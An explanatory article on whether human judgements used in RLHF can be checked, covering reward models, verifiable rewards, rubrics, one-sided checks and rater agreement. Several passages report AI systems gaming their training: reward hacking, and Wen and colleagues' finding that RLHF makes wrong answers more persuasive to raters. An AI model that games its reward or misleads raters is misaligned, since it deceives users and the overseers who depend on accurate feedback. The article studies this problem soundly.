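# Verifiability of human feedback in AI training

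## How human judgements are used to train AI models

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model on people's judgements of its outputs. A rater reads the model's answers and picks the better of two, gives an answer a score, or marks it right or wrong. Developers train a second model to predict these judgements, then adjust the first model until the second scores its outputs highly. The method became widely known with the release of ChatGPT at the end of 2022 and remains a standard stage in the training of AI assistants. Its value depends on the quality of the judgements. Developers can check some judgements against a correct answer, but for others no such answer exists, or it costs too much to find or comes too late.

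A language model is first trained to predict text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with the opening words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". An untuned version of Meta's Llama 3.1 continued with George W. Bush, then went on to executive orders, legal deadlines and calendar trivia. Tülu 3, a model with further training, known as post-training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped. Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example answers. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then moves the model towards the kinds of answer that people prefer. A later stage of reinforcement learning uses automatic checks instead of raters to improve the model's mathematics and programming.

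### One comparison, from the rater to the model

The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) gives an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on many language models. When asked who the president of South Africa is, one model answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa, adding that office-holders change and that a recent source would be worth checking. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer.

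For training, developers keep only the question, the preferred answer and the other answer, not the rater's reason. The training example would look the same whether the rater knew that Zuma had left office or simply liked the longer and more careful reply.

One choice carries little information, so developers collect many and fit a reward model to them. They typically take a language model, remove the layer that predicts the next word, and put in its place a layer that produces a single number. This number, *r*, is the score of an answer to a given prompt. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952. For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the probability that a rater prefers A is

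$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The chance that the rater picks A depends only on how far A's score exceeds B's. If the scores are equal, the chance is 50%. A lead of one point makes it 73%, and a lead of two points 88%. The formula therefore predicts that raters will sometimes pick the lower-scoring answer, and more often when the scores are close.

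Fitting means finding the scores that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair, the training program uses the formula to compute the probability of the rater's choice, then takes the negative logarithm of that probability as a penalty. If the preferred answer leads by two points, the penalty is 0.13. If it trails by two points, the penalty is 2.13, and the program adjusts the scores much more. Over many pairs, the reward model learns whatever features of the text are associated with being chosen.

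The formula uses only the differences between scores. Adding five points to every answer's score would not change any prediction, so a score alone cannot show whether an answer is right or wrong. If both answers in a pair are false, the comparison still produces a winner. Lambert likewise notes that the chosen answer in the data is often just better than the alternative shown, and need not be correct.

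The basic formula also treats all raters as identical. Liu and colleagues describe a common fix, which multiplies the difference in scores by a number for each rater's reliability. A rater with a value near zero chooses almost at random, while one with a high value nearly always picks the higher-scoring answer. They point out that a single number per rater is still crude, because the same person may be reliable on some kinds of prompt and unreliable on others.

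The last step trains the policy, which is the model that developers want to improve, seen as a rule that gives every possible answer a probability. The policy writes answers to a fresh set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes the high-scoring answers more probable. No rater takes part in this loop. The usual objective is to maximise

$$\text{average } r \;-\; \tau \times D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

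The second term, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from those of the model before this stage, and τ sets how heavily that movement is penalised. Developers add the penalty because the reward model is imperfect. Without it, the policy can drift towards odd answers that happen to score well, a failure known as reward hacking. Another popular method, direct preference optimisation, skips the separate reward model and adjusts the policy directly on the rated pairs. It makes the same Bradley-Terry assumption and depends just as much on the rater's choice.

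### What is wanted, what the rater says, what the reward model predicts

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) distinguish three kinds of reward. The true reward is what the developer wants from an output, such as a correct answer or a working program. The rated reward is the judgement of a human rater, who usually works alone and under time pressure. The predicted reward is the reward model's estimate of that judgement, and it is the only one of the three used directly to train the policy.

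In the South African example, the true reward depends on who held the office. The rated reward is the preference for GPT-4's answer. The predicted reward is the score that a reward model, trained on this choice and thousands of others, would give to an answer that nobody has rated.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), some error comes from the gap between the reward that the reward model predicts and the reward raters give, and more data usually narrows this gap. Error also comes from the gap between the raters' reward and the true reward. Over many ratings, slips unrelated to the content tend to cancel out, but habits that raters share, such as favouring longer answers, do not. A reward model that imitates raters more closely will also reproduce these habits more closely.

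Wen and colleagues had people judge computer programs, and found in a pilot study that the raters mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own, 2.4 per program on average. For training, they therefore built a predicted reward that gave a program full marks if it passed the two easiest tests for the problem. The true reward required it to pass all the tests, about 34 on average. The two-test reward correlated with the raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as well as one rater's verdicts correlated with another's (0.63), while the true reward correlated with them at only 0.49. The two-test reward, though deliberately shallow, was thus a better model of the raters than the true reward was. A reward model trained to predict raters should resemble the shallow check, which is worrying because a program can pass two easy tests and still be wrong.

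The true reward is sometimes the developers' own judgement rather than a fact about the world. OpenAI's 2022 *InstructGPT* project, which set the pattern for RLHF, used raters as stand-ins for its researchers. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) calls this the extension model, and notes that OpenAI tended to turn away candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Under this model, a rating is "wrong" if the researchers would not have given it. Whether a rating can also be checked against something firmer than the researchers' judgement depends on the task.

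### Who the raters are and what they judge

Most developers buy ratings from companies that recruit and manage the raters. Lambert describes a small contract as about $500,000 for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Buyers expect to throw away more of the early batches because both sides are still settling what the instructions mean. Lambert says one human comparison costs a dollar or more, and sometimes over ten dollars.

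Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.8, released with the model, has a section on crowd workers, as does its later card for Claude Opus 5. According to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents, the Opus 4.8 card states that Anthropic engages these workers through data work platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing". *RLBFF* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) used an NVIDIA dataset of comments on model answers, written by more than 7,000 people in over 80 regions. Ordinary users also supply judgements when they press a thumbs-up button or choose between two replies in a chat window.

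Comparing answers is still the usual format. Raters often mark how strongly they prefer one answer, either on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better" or on an eight-point scale that rules out ties. Developers commonly reduce the result to a win or loss before training. Scores for single answers are less popular for training, partly because raters use the scale differently, so one may give a three where another would give a four.

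A newer format breaks the judgement into a rubric, a list of criteria for one particular prompt. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibition. Its hard rules include naming exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period, and its softer principles cover clarity and engaging language. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) presents such checklists as a middle ground between automatic checks and preference rankings. In training, a language model generally applies the rubric, and often one has written it too, so people may only set or correct the criteria. In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (2026), Bansal, Amer and colleagues give this work to subject-matter experts. People can also apply the criteria themselves. Wang and colleagues built a test for reward models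 from human yes-or-no verdicts on points such as "contains incorrect information" and "key information is missing", and kept only the verdicts on which all three raters agreed.

Software agents carry out a task over many steps by running programs and editing files, so raters have much more to review than a paragraph of text. Developers publish little about how raters handle such runs. Business Insider's *Inside the unseen operation to turbocharge Claude Code* describes a similar task, in which contractors with software engineering backgrounds compared code from two models, without knowing which versions they were, and chose the one they preferred under guidelines from Snorkel, a data-labelling company. The contractors were judging the finished code, which does not show that anyone reviewed each step of a long run.

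Some RLHF stages now use no new raters. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an open recipe for post-training, takes prompts from an existing preference dataset, ignores its human labels, and scores the policy's answers with a reward model that another group had released. Any human judgement in that stage comes from people who never saw the policy's answers.

### Rewards without a rater

In some tasks, a program can score the model's output. If the task is to add up all prime numbers below 20, a few lines of code can extract the model's final answer, compare it with the stored answer, 77, and return a reward of 1 or 0. For a programming task, the check can be a set of unit tests, which run the model's code on known inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. These rewards are called verifiable rewards, and training on them is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a term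 that Lambert and his co-workers coined in 2024. The policy attempts each problem several times, the algorithm makes the successful attempts more probable, and the cycle repeats many times over the same problems. This training produced the "reasoning" models, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1.

Verifiable rewards involve no learned imitation of a rater for the policy to exploit, but the check covers only what someone could write down beforehand. Lambert's contrasting example is a request to explain opportunity cost, where a good answer has to be clear, complete and useful as well as accurate, and comparing it with a stored answer can't establish that. Even in mathematics a checker can be too strict. Wang and colleagues give an example in which the correct answer "180 minutes" is rejected because the stored answer is "3 hours". They also report that recent general-purpose models with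 published weights use both RLHF and RLVR. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubric rewards for open ones worked better than using either kind alone.

A language model can also replace the rater, at a cost that Lambert puts at less than a cent per judgement. He still expects human data to stay in use. As a rule of thumb, he says that human ratings are noisy but have little bias, while AI ratings are consistent but heavily biased. The claim of little bias is hard to reconcile with his own chapter on preference data, which warns that raters reward flattery, length and familiar formatting. The importance of these habits depends on how often they lead raters to accept something false.

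### Approval and correctness

Suppose a model gives 100 answers, someone knows which are right, and a rater who does not know accepts or rejects each one.

| | Rater accepts | Rater rejects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Wrong answers | 16 | 24 | 40 |
| All answers | 70 | 30 | 100 |

Approval is the share of answers that the rater accepts, here 70%. Correctness is the share that are in fact right, 60%. The true positive rate is the share of right answers that the rater accepts, 54 out of 60, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of wrong answers that the rater accepts, 16 out of 40, or 40%. These quantities fit together:

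approval = true positive rate × correctness + false positive rate × (1 − correctness)

With the numbers above, the share of answers accepted is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.70. Of every 70 accepted answers, 16 are wrong, or about 23%. This differs from the false positive rate, which is the share of wrong answers that are accepted, here 40%. For comparisons, the nearest equivalent to the false positive rate is how often the rater picks the wrong answer when one answer in the pair is right and the other is wrong.

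A developer who has only the ratings sees only the bottom row of the table. That row would show the same 70% approval if 70 answers were right and the rater made no mistakes. Approval can also rise when the answers are no more correct. If training leaves the 60 right answers unchanged but makes the wrong ones more persuasive, so that the rater accepts 24 of them instead of 16, approval rises to 78% while correctness stays at 60%. Wen and colleagues report this kind of pattern after RLHF. To distinguish it from real improvement, the developer needs to fill in the upper two rows, which requires finding out which answers are right without relying on the ratings.

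## What makes a judgement checkable

A developer can fill in those two rows only where the judgements are verifiable. A judgement is verifiable when four conditions hold:

1. A ground truth exists, meaning a correct verdict that does not depend on what this rater thinks.
2. Someone knows a procedure for reaching it.
3. The cost of the procedure is bearable.
4. The result arrives in time to be of use.

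Whether a check costs too much or takes too long depends on its purpose. Suppose a tax specialist charges $50 to settle which of two answers is right. Settling 500,000 comparisons for training would cost $25 million, which few developers would pay. Settling 1,000 of them to estimate how often the raters are wrong would cost $50,000. The same kind of judgement can therefore be verifiable for an audit but not for producing training rewards.

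### What is left when a condition fails

Suppose a rater picks the warmer of two greetings. If warmth is only a matter of how a greeting strikes people, there is no correct answer. A developer can count how many other people pick the same greeting, but that count doesn't show that the minority made a mistake.

A ground truth can exist even when no one can check it. If a model states what Socrates ate on the morning of his trial, the statement is true or false, but no surviving record shows which. A rater can reject an answer that mentions tomatoes, which came to Europe nearly two thousand years later, but can only judge how plausible the remaining answers are.

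More often, a procedure for checking exists but takes too much time or money. The alignment researcher John Wentworth (2024), in a discussion under his post *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, imagines a company whose 100 workers each make one part of a product that works only if every part does. If the product fails, there is a definite answer to whether the maker of one connector did a good job, but finding it would be a large and expensive project in itself. Fact-checking is a more ordinary case. As the AI researcher Jason Wei (2025) notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing the essay. A rater who can't spend that long will check only a few statements and may miss the false ones. If 2 of an essay's 40 statements are false and the rater checks 3 at random, the chance of missing both is 85%.

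Checking a judgement can also cause harm. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note by a member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, discusses tasks that are "unsafe to verify". The most direct way to test whether a drug works is to give it to a patient, but if the drug is dangerous the patient may die. Experiments in a petri dish are safe but provide less evidence about how the drug affects patients. The author expects the same trade-off in research on making AI systems safe, because nobody can responsibly deploy a very powerful system just to find out whether it is dangerous.

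Time can be the only obstacle to checking a judgement. In Wei's example, anyone can propose in a second that people eat only bison and broccoli, but learning whether the diet benefits the general population would take years, so a rater asked about it today can only predict the result.

### Wei's five properties

The "verifier's law" in Wei's essay holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. Wei breaks verifiability into five properties: people agree on what a good solution is, checking one solution takes seconds, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely tracks the solution's quality, and many solutions to the same problem are easy to rank from worse to better.

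Most of this list explains what "bearable cost" and "in time" mean when a policy makes millions of attempts. A ten-minute check by an expert is practical for an audit but too slow at that scale. Ranking matters because a policy learns nothing from a right-or-wrong check on a problem where every attempt fails. Wei accepts that most benchmarks don't allow such ranking, but says that averaging right-or-wrong results over many examples can make up for it.

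He also explains that a developer can make a task more verifiable by doing some of the work beforehand. Once someone has worked out the answer to a competition problem, it's easy to check any number of attempts against it. If an expert spends two hours finding the answer and the model tries the problem 1,000 times, that averages about seven seconds of the expert's time per check. Test cases written in advance make programs easier to check in the same way. The method helps less when many answers are acceptable. For "Name a Dutch soccer player", a list of famous players confirms some answers, but someone still has to look up any name that isn't on it.

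The first property on the list has a weakness, because Wei labels it "objective truth" but explains it as everyone agreeing what good solutions are. People can agree and be wrong, as most 19th-century physicists were when they believed that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether. They can also disagree about a question that has a definite answer, such as whether a bridge will stand for fifty years. Under the definition above, a verdict must be correct, whether or not people agree on it. The next section discusses what agreement can show.

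Wei's evidence for the law is also limited. He points out that virtually all popular benchmarks of the past ten years have the first four properties, and that AI systems have solved most of the benchmarks people have proposed. But he adds that a benchmark without those properties would be unlikely to become popular. Tasks that are hard to check are therefore mostly missing from his evidence, so it doesn't measure how much more slowly AI improves on them.

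### Seven judgements

The table applies the four conditions to seven judgements, starting with the easiest to check.

| Judgement | What would settle it | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 23 = 391 | Doing the multiplication | Nothing |
| This program sorts any list correctly | A proof | Proofs are costly, and tests cover only some lists |
| This patient should take drug A, not drug B | Seeing the same patient on each drug | The patient's history contains only one of the two |
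| This event has a 30% chance of happening by 2036 | The outcomes of many such forecasts | Ten years, and one outcome settles little |
| This research agenda is promising | Later results, in part | Years, and no agreed measure of success |
| This poem is better than that one | Depends on what "better" means | Possibly no ground truth |
| Breaking this promise would be wrong | Depends on what moral claims are | Possibly no ground truth, and no agreed procedure |

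A rater who approves a medical recommendation makes a single judgement about several things, only some of which can be verified. A pharmacist can check the dose in a minute, and a trial on thousands of patients can show which drug does better on average. Neither shows how a particular patient would have done on the other drug.

The forecast is hard to check for a different reason. If an event given a 30% chance happens, that doesn't make the forecaster wrong, because such events should happen three times in ten. Checking the forecast requires gathering many of the forecaster's 30% forecasts and seeing whether about three in ten of the events occurred, which tests the forecaster more than any single forecast.

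The research agenda is what safety researchers call a fuzzy task. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, such as proving a theorem, where success is verifiable and experts reliably agree on the answer. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about the result. *benchmarking real work*, a post on testing AI systems, distinguishes two reasons a task can be fuzzy. Either nobody has made the goal clear, or the goal is clear but it is hard to tell whether an attempt achieved it. Both reasons apply to the research agenda. People may disagree about whether it should produce a theory or a working method, and even after agreeing, they would have to wait to find out whether it had succeeded. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* reports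 a common argument that even peer review often can't show how much an idea will matter.

Human ratings can be good even when the task is fuzzy. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of deciding whether a photograph shows a bus, which people do reliably even though few could write down a rule for it. They also class writing as an easy fuzzy task. The dangerous tasks are those they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, for which human judgement is systematically flawed. These include deciding which lines of research deserve resources and judging how far an experiment on one AI system supports conclusions about another.

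To claim that human judgement on a task is systematically flawed, we need cases where the truth later became known. Bowkis and colleagues take theirs from the history of science. One is the aether, which physicists gave up only after Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905. Such cases show that expert judgement can be systematically flawed, but not how often raters misjudge research plans today. To measure this, Bowkis and colleagues propose using finished research projects whose results came too late to be in a model's training data. The people running the test know the results and can compare them with judgements made without that knowledge.

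### Checks that work in only one direction

Many checks can show that an output is wrong but not that it is right. For example, *LLM's Verification Problem*, a 2026 post, suggests clicking a link to find out whether a language model invented it. A dead link discredits the citation, but a working link shows only that the page exists, and the page may not support what the model wrote.

Xu, He and colleagues (2026) study this situation, which they call one-sided verifiability, in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. They describe three types of check. The first runs a program on a few public tests. The second tests whether the answer to a logic puzzle meets necessary constraints, such as the required format and the permitted values. The third uses a language model to look for errors in a solution. Failing any of these checks is strong evidence against the output,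 but passing means only that the check found no errors.

The results of the checks were then compared with the true answers, using solutions written by two small language models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. Every solution that failed the public tests or the constraints was wrong, because a correct solution must meet all of these requirements. When the language model doing the checking reported an error, the solution was wrong in 95.8% to 97.4% of cases. A pass was much less reliable, since 19.7% to 77.5% of the solutions that passed were wrong, depending on the benchmark.

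The checks also differed in how many wrong solutions they caught. Public tests caught between 82% and 91% of wrong programs, and constraint checks caught between 35% and 56% of wrong puzzle answers. The language model's error reports were reliable, but it caught only 9% to 13% of wrong solutions to olympiad-level problems.

Even when a check catches most errors, many of the answers that pass can be wrong. On the programming benchmark TACO, public tests caught 87.9% of the smaller model's wrong programs, yet 64.5% of the programs that passed were wrong. These figures imply that only about 6% of all the model's programs were right. Out of 1,000 programs, about 62 would be right, and the tests would reject about 825 of the 938 wrong ones, leaving 113 wrong programs among 175 passes. On CodeContests, another programming benchmark, the tests caught a similar share of wrong programs, 91.3%, but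 only 20.7% of the passes were wrong, because the model was right about a quarter of the time. The reliability of a pass depends on how often the model is right to begin with, and a developer who has only the check does not know that rate.

Ordinary training with verifiable rewards treats a pass as success, but Xu and colleagues trained only on the failures. Their method makes rejected solutions less probable and does not directly reward those that passed. It adjusts the model less when few attempts at a problem passed, and not at all when every attempt failed, because there is then no indication of where better solutions might lie. For the smaller model, the share of problems solved at least once in 16 attempts, averaged over five benchmarks, was 46.9% before training, 48.9% after ordinary training and 52.9% after training on failures. On the olympiad problems, however, ordinary training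 gave the larger model a slightly better result.

A human rater's verdict is often one-sided in the same way. A rater who finds a false date in an essay has shown that the essay contains an error, but one who finds none may have looked in the wrong places. A person's rejection is less reliable than a failed test, though, because a rater can reject a correct answer out of ignorance. Xu and colleagues make the same point about language models that look for errors, and say that the reliability of the models' rejections has to be measured.

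### Splitting a judgement into yes-or-no questions

Rubrics replace an overall judgement that is hard to check with smaller ones, at least some of which can be checked. For example, few people would know how to check the verdict "this is a good sonnet about the sea", but a computer can check that the poem has fourteen lines, and a reader can say whether it mentions the sea.

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, write a rubric as a list of criteria, each with a weight *w*. A grader gives each criterion a result *b*, which is 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if not. The reward is the weighted share of criteria met:

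$$r = \frac{\sum_i w_i b_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

They divide the criteria into two types. Simple rules check the criteria they call verifiable, such as format and word count, and a language model judges the rest, such as tone or depth of reasoning. A yes-or-no question is not always checkable. "Does the poem have fourteen lines?" and "Is the poem moving?" are both yes-or-no questions, but only the first has an undisputed procedure for answering it. The choice of grader can also affect the trained model's performance. When Li and colleagues trained a model for medical questions with four different grading models, its score on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, ranged from 60.3 to 66.4.

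Choosing how to weight the criteria is another judgement. Suppose one answer is accurate but hard to read, and another is easy to read but contains an error. If accuracy has weight 3 and readability weight 1, the first answer scores 0.75 and the second 0.25. Swapping the weights reverses the scores. Two people can therefore agree on which criteria each answer meets and still disagree about which answer is better, and checking the criteria more carefully would not settle the disagreement.

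Merely plausible answers also meet broad criteria as easily as good answers do. Li and colleagues had language models compare pairs of strong answers and turn the differences into stricter criteria. In one example, "Is the code correct?" became a question about whether the code handles an unusual input within a time limit. Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each, and even a strong model, Qwen3-235B, scored only about 0.6. The stricter criteria separate answers better, but language models wrote them, so a low score means that an answer lacks what those models listed as features of an excellent answer.

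In reinforcement learning with binary flexible feedback (RLBFF), Wang and colleagues had a language model read raters' written comments and extract principles with a yes-or-no verdict on each, such as "accuracy of information: yes" or "code readability: no". The model also had to cite the passage in the comment that supported each verdict. The researchers chose yes-or-no verdicts because raters mean different things by words like "slightly" and "moderately".

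The data that Wang and colleagues discarded shows how much of a judgement this format leaves out. They removed verdicts on overall helpfulness (4.5% of the total) because these concern the whole answer and not one principle. They also removed the 13.8% in which the answer met a principle only "partially". The largest loss came from a rule that kept a principle only if each of the other raters had mentioned something similar. Of 1.2 million principles, about 100,000 remained, or 1.27 per comment. Wang and colleagues accepted that this would discard some correct principles, since they had plenty and wanted to avoid training on mistaken ones. However, if one rater notices a false claim that the others missed, the rule discards that observation even though it could be checked.

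Three volunteers then reviewed 126 of the extracted principles and verdicts. The majority agreed with the extraction in 88.9% of cases, although agreement among the volunteers was only moderate (0.447, where 0 is chance and 1 is complete agreement). They checked whether the extracted verdict matched the comment, not whether the comment was right about the model's answer.

Some judgements stay difficult however finely they are divided. Bowkis and colleagues consider an assessment of whether a new AI system is safe. Part of that assessment might be judging how relevant a particular experiment is, and experts may disagree even about that. Combining the parts can also introduce errors. Ten studies may each point to safety while all depending on one unproven assumption, and anyone who counts them as ten separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. A rubric that adds up weighted scores does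 not account for this kind of dependence.

### Is checking easier than producing?

If checking an output is generally easier than producing it, people can supervise AI systems on tasks that people could not do themselves. Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, holds that checking is much easier in almost every field of research and development. Jan Leike, who has led alignment research at OpenAI and Anthropic, takes a similar view, and argues in his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* that it holds for academic research, including research on AI alignment. He allows for exceptions, such as that encrypting a message is easier than breaking the encryption, and signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. An audience member pointed out that digital signatures are the reverse, because they are very hard to produce without the secret key but anyone can verify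 them.

Wentworth disagrees, and as far as he can tell, this is the main difference between his outlook and Christiano's. He expects that if he thoroughly researched any object in his house, such as the refrigerator or the desk chair, he would usually find flaws that he had not noticed and would have paid to avoid. Because buyers don't notice these flaws, manufacturers have little reason to fix them. He expects people who delegate work to AI systems to end up in the same position as these buyers.

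Wentworth also thinks the opposite view appeals to people with a background in computer science because they often have in mind a class of problems called NP. Roughly, these are problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, such as a completed Sudoku. He argues that NP is a poor guide to other problems because it is defined by ease of checking. For example, he could not write down a test for whether a refrigerator is the best one for him, tell from a single biology paper whether its main result is correct, or be sure that a contractor's code has no security holes.

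One reader of the post objected that researching popular products more often reveals clever features than hidden faults, and that a buyer with limited time only needs a purchase that makes life better, whether or not a better product was possible. This is a fair objection to the refrigerator example, and it applies to ratings too, since a rater comparing two answers does not have to know whether a third would beat them both. Another reader asked for cases that would test the disagreement. Wentworth answered that his claim is testable, but that testing it would take a lot of work because it would mean researching many different things in depth. The household examples therefore remain his expectation and are not backed by a count of cases.

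Part of the dispute comes from comparing different tasks. Someone writing a program can stay with methods they understand, while someone checking programs has to deal with whatever other people send. For example, it is easy to write a program that obviously stops, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary program will ever stop. Christiano replies to this kind of example that the checker can refuse anything unclear and ask for a simpler version. That works when the checker knows that something is unclear, but not when the work looks clear and contains a mistake, which is more likely if someone is trying to hide one.

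In computer security, the standard example, an attacker needs only one hidden flaw, while the defender has to examine the entire program. Christiano accepts that finding a flaw can be extremely hard, but argues that confirming one is easy once it has been pointed out, so one AI system could search for flaws in another's work and people could judge its reports. A confirmed flaw shows that the program is unsafe, but raters can't conclude that it is safe when the search finds nothing, because the search may have missed a flaw.

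RLHF also rewards wrong outputs that raters accept, so it produces a similar pressure even when no one intends to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that the errors left after training will be concentrated among those that reviewers are least likely to catch. If so, a rater who does well on a random sample of outputs from before training may do worse on the trained model's outputs for the same task.

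For raters, how hard the work is to check matters more than whether checking it is easier than producing it. A proof that took ten years to find may take a month to verify, but a rater with twenty minutes can do neither. Christiano may well be right about researchers who have weeks to check work and can send it back with questions. Paid raters usually lack both the time and the chance to ask questions. Wentworth's premise about unnoticed faults fits them better, because a fault that a rater does not notice does not affect the rating.

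### Values and taste

It is unclear whether a rater has anything to be wrong about when judging the poem or the promise in the table. On one view, the rater's preference determines which response is better. If a user asks for two versions of a birthday message and likes the second more, the second is better for that purpose. On this view, the only thing to check is whether the user made a slip, such as pressing the wrong button or reading carelessly. Asking again would expose such slips, though people's preferences also change over time.

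On the other view, a preference is evidence about something that the person can get wrong. Wentworth takes this view, saying that neither his stated values nor the preferences revealed by his choices are identical to his long-term values. A person may enjoy an answer that praises their business plan and be worse off for having read it. If they rate it highly because they enjoyed it, the rating is honest but wrong about what was good for them. This view allows for a ground truth but gives no agreed way to find it. Later regret and choices made with more information are some evidence, but people can also be wrong in hindsight.

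The first view is more convincing for the birthday message, because the user wants to enjoy the text and is the best judge of whether they did. The second is more convincing for the business plan, where the user wants the business to survive and is not the best judge of whether the advice will help.

Paid raters complicate both views because they usually judge on behalf of other people. A rater's own liking for a poem is then only a guess about what those people would like. A survey can establish which poem most readers of a magazine prefer, even if there is no fact about which poem is better. A sincere rater with excellent taste can therefore still be wrong about what the magazine's readers prefer.

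Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false independently of what anyone thinks, and those who believe they are have no agreed method for settling them. A developer can avoid this dispute by writing rules and asking whether an answer complies with them, or by treating its own researchers' judgement as the standard, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT. Ratings can then be checked against the rules or the researchers' judgement, but whether the rules themselves are right is as hard to check as before.

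Stored comparisons leave out the rater's reason, so they do not show whether the rater was stating a personal preference, predicting what users would like, applying a written rule or judging which answer was true. Nobody can call the rating wrong without knowing which of these the rater was doing.

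## Agreement between raters and what it can show

When nobody knows the right answers, a developer can still give the same outputs to several raters and compare their judgments. If the raters disagree, some of them are wrong or they are answering different questions. The developer learns less when they agree, because they can all make the same mistake.

### Agreement rates and kappa

The simplest measure is the agreement rate, the share of items on which two raters give the same verdict. It can be high even when neither rater reads the answers. If each accepts 90% of them at random, the two will agree on about 82%, because both will accept 81% and both will reject 1%.

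Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement rate, and $p_e$ is the agreement rate expected if each rater still accepted the same share of answers but their verdicts were unrelated. Kappa is 1 for complete agreement, 0 for chance agreement and negative for agreement worse than chance. If two raters each accept 90% of answers and agree on 90%, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If they each accept half of the answers and agree on 90%, kappa is 0.80.

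Kappa also depends on the mix of items. Two raters who are each right 80% of the time, and whose errors are unrelated, agree on 68% of items, since both are right on 64% and both wrong on 4%. If half of the answers they judge are correct, their kappa is 0.36. If 90% are correct, it is 0.17. A low kappa therefore doesn't prove that raters were careless. Researchers often describe values between 0.41 and 0.60 as "moderate", but the cut-offs for such labels are conventions that aren't based on evidence.

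Neither measure shows how accurate the raters are. If two raters make unrelated errors on yes-or-no questions and each is right 70% of the time, they agree on 58% of items. They also agree on 58% if each is right only 30% of the time. Two raters who both wrongly believe that Jacob Zuma is still president of South Africa will agree every time the question comes up.

### Majority votes and shared mistakes

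Developers often collect several verdicts on an item and keep the majority verdict. Suppose each rater is right 70% of the time and the errors are independent. With three raters, all three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78% of the time. The majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the panel grows.

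Now suppose that every rater gets the same 20% of items wrong, perhaps because those answers contain a common misconception. Each rater can still be right on 70% of all items by being right on 87.5% of the others. But a panel of any size can be right on at most 80% of all items.

| Raters on the panel | Majority right, independent errors | Majority right, 20% of items wrong for all |
|---|---|---|
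| 1 | 70% | 70% |
| 3 | 78% | 77% |
| 5 | 84% | 79% |
| 11 | 92% | 80% |
| 21 | 97% | 80% |

With three raters per item, the two cases differ by less than two points, so a developer gets about the same quality either way. The difference becomes noticeable when the developer adds more raters to improve quality.

In this example, the panel whose raters agree more has the less accurate majority. Two raters with independent errors agree on 58% of items, while two raters who share errors on 20% of items agree on 82.5%. The second panel looks much more reliable, although its members are individually no more accurate.

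Keeping only the items on which all raters agree, as the NVIDIA researchers did for their test of reward models, has the same weakness. A unanimous verdict from three raters is right 93% of the time if their errors are independent, but only 73% of the time with the shared errors, because all three also agree on every item that misleads them all.

### Estimating accuracy from disagreement

A majority vote counts all raters equally. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method for estimating how accurate each rater is without knowing any of the right answers. It works because accurate raters agree with each other more often than inaccurate ones do.

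A simple case shows how this works. Suppose the verdicts are yes or no and each rater is equally accurate on right and wrong answers. Write a rater's accuracy *a* as an edge over guessing, *c* = 2*a* − 1, so that 90% accuracy becomes 0.8 and 50% becomes 0. If the errors of raters *i* and *j* are independent, their agreement rate $A_{ij}$ satisfies

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = c_i \times c_j$$

Suppose the first and second raters agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 58%, and the second and third on 56%. Doubling each rate and subtracting 1 gives 0.48, 0.16 and 0.12. Multiplying the first two numbers and dividing by the third cancels the other raters' edges and leaves the square of the first rater's edge, 0.48 × 0.16 / 0.12 = 0.64. The first rater's edge is therefore 0.8, which means an accuracy of 90%. The same steps give an accuracy of 80% for the second rater and 60% for the third. An edge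 of −0.8 has the same square, so the method also requires the assumption that raters generally do better than chance.

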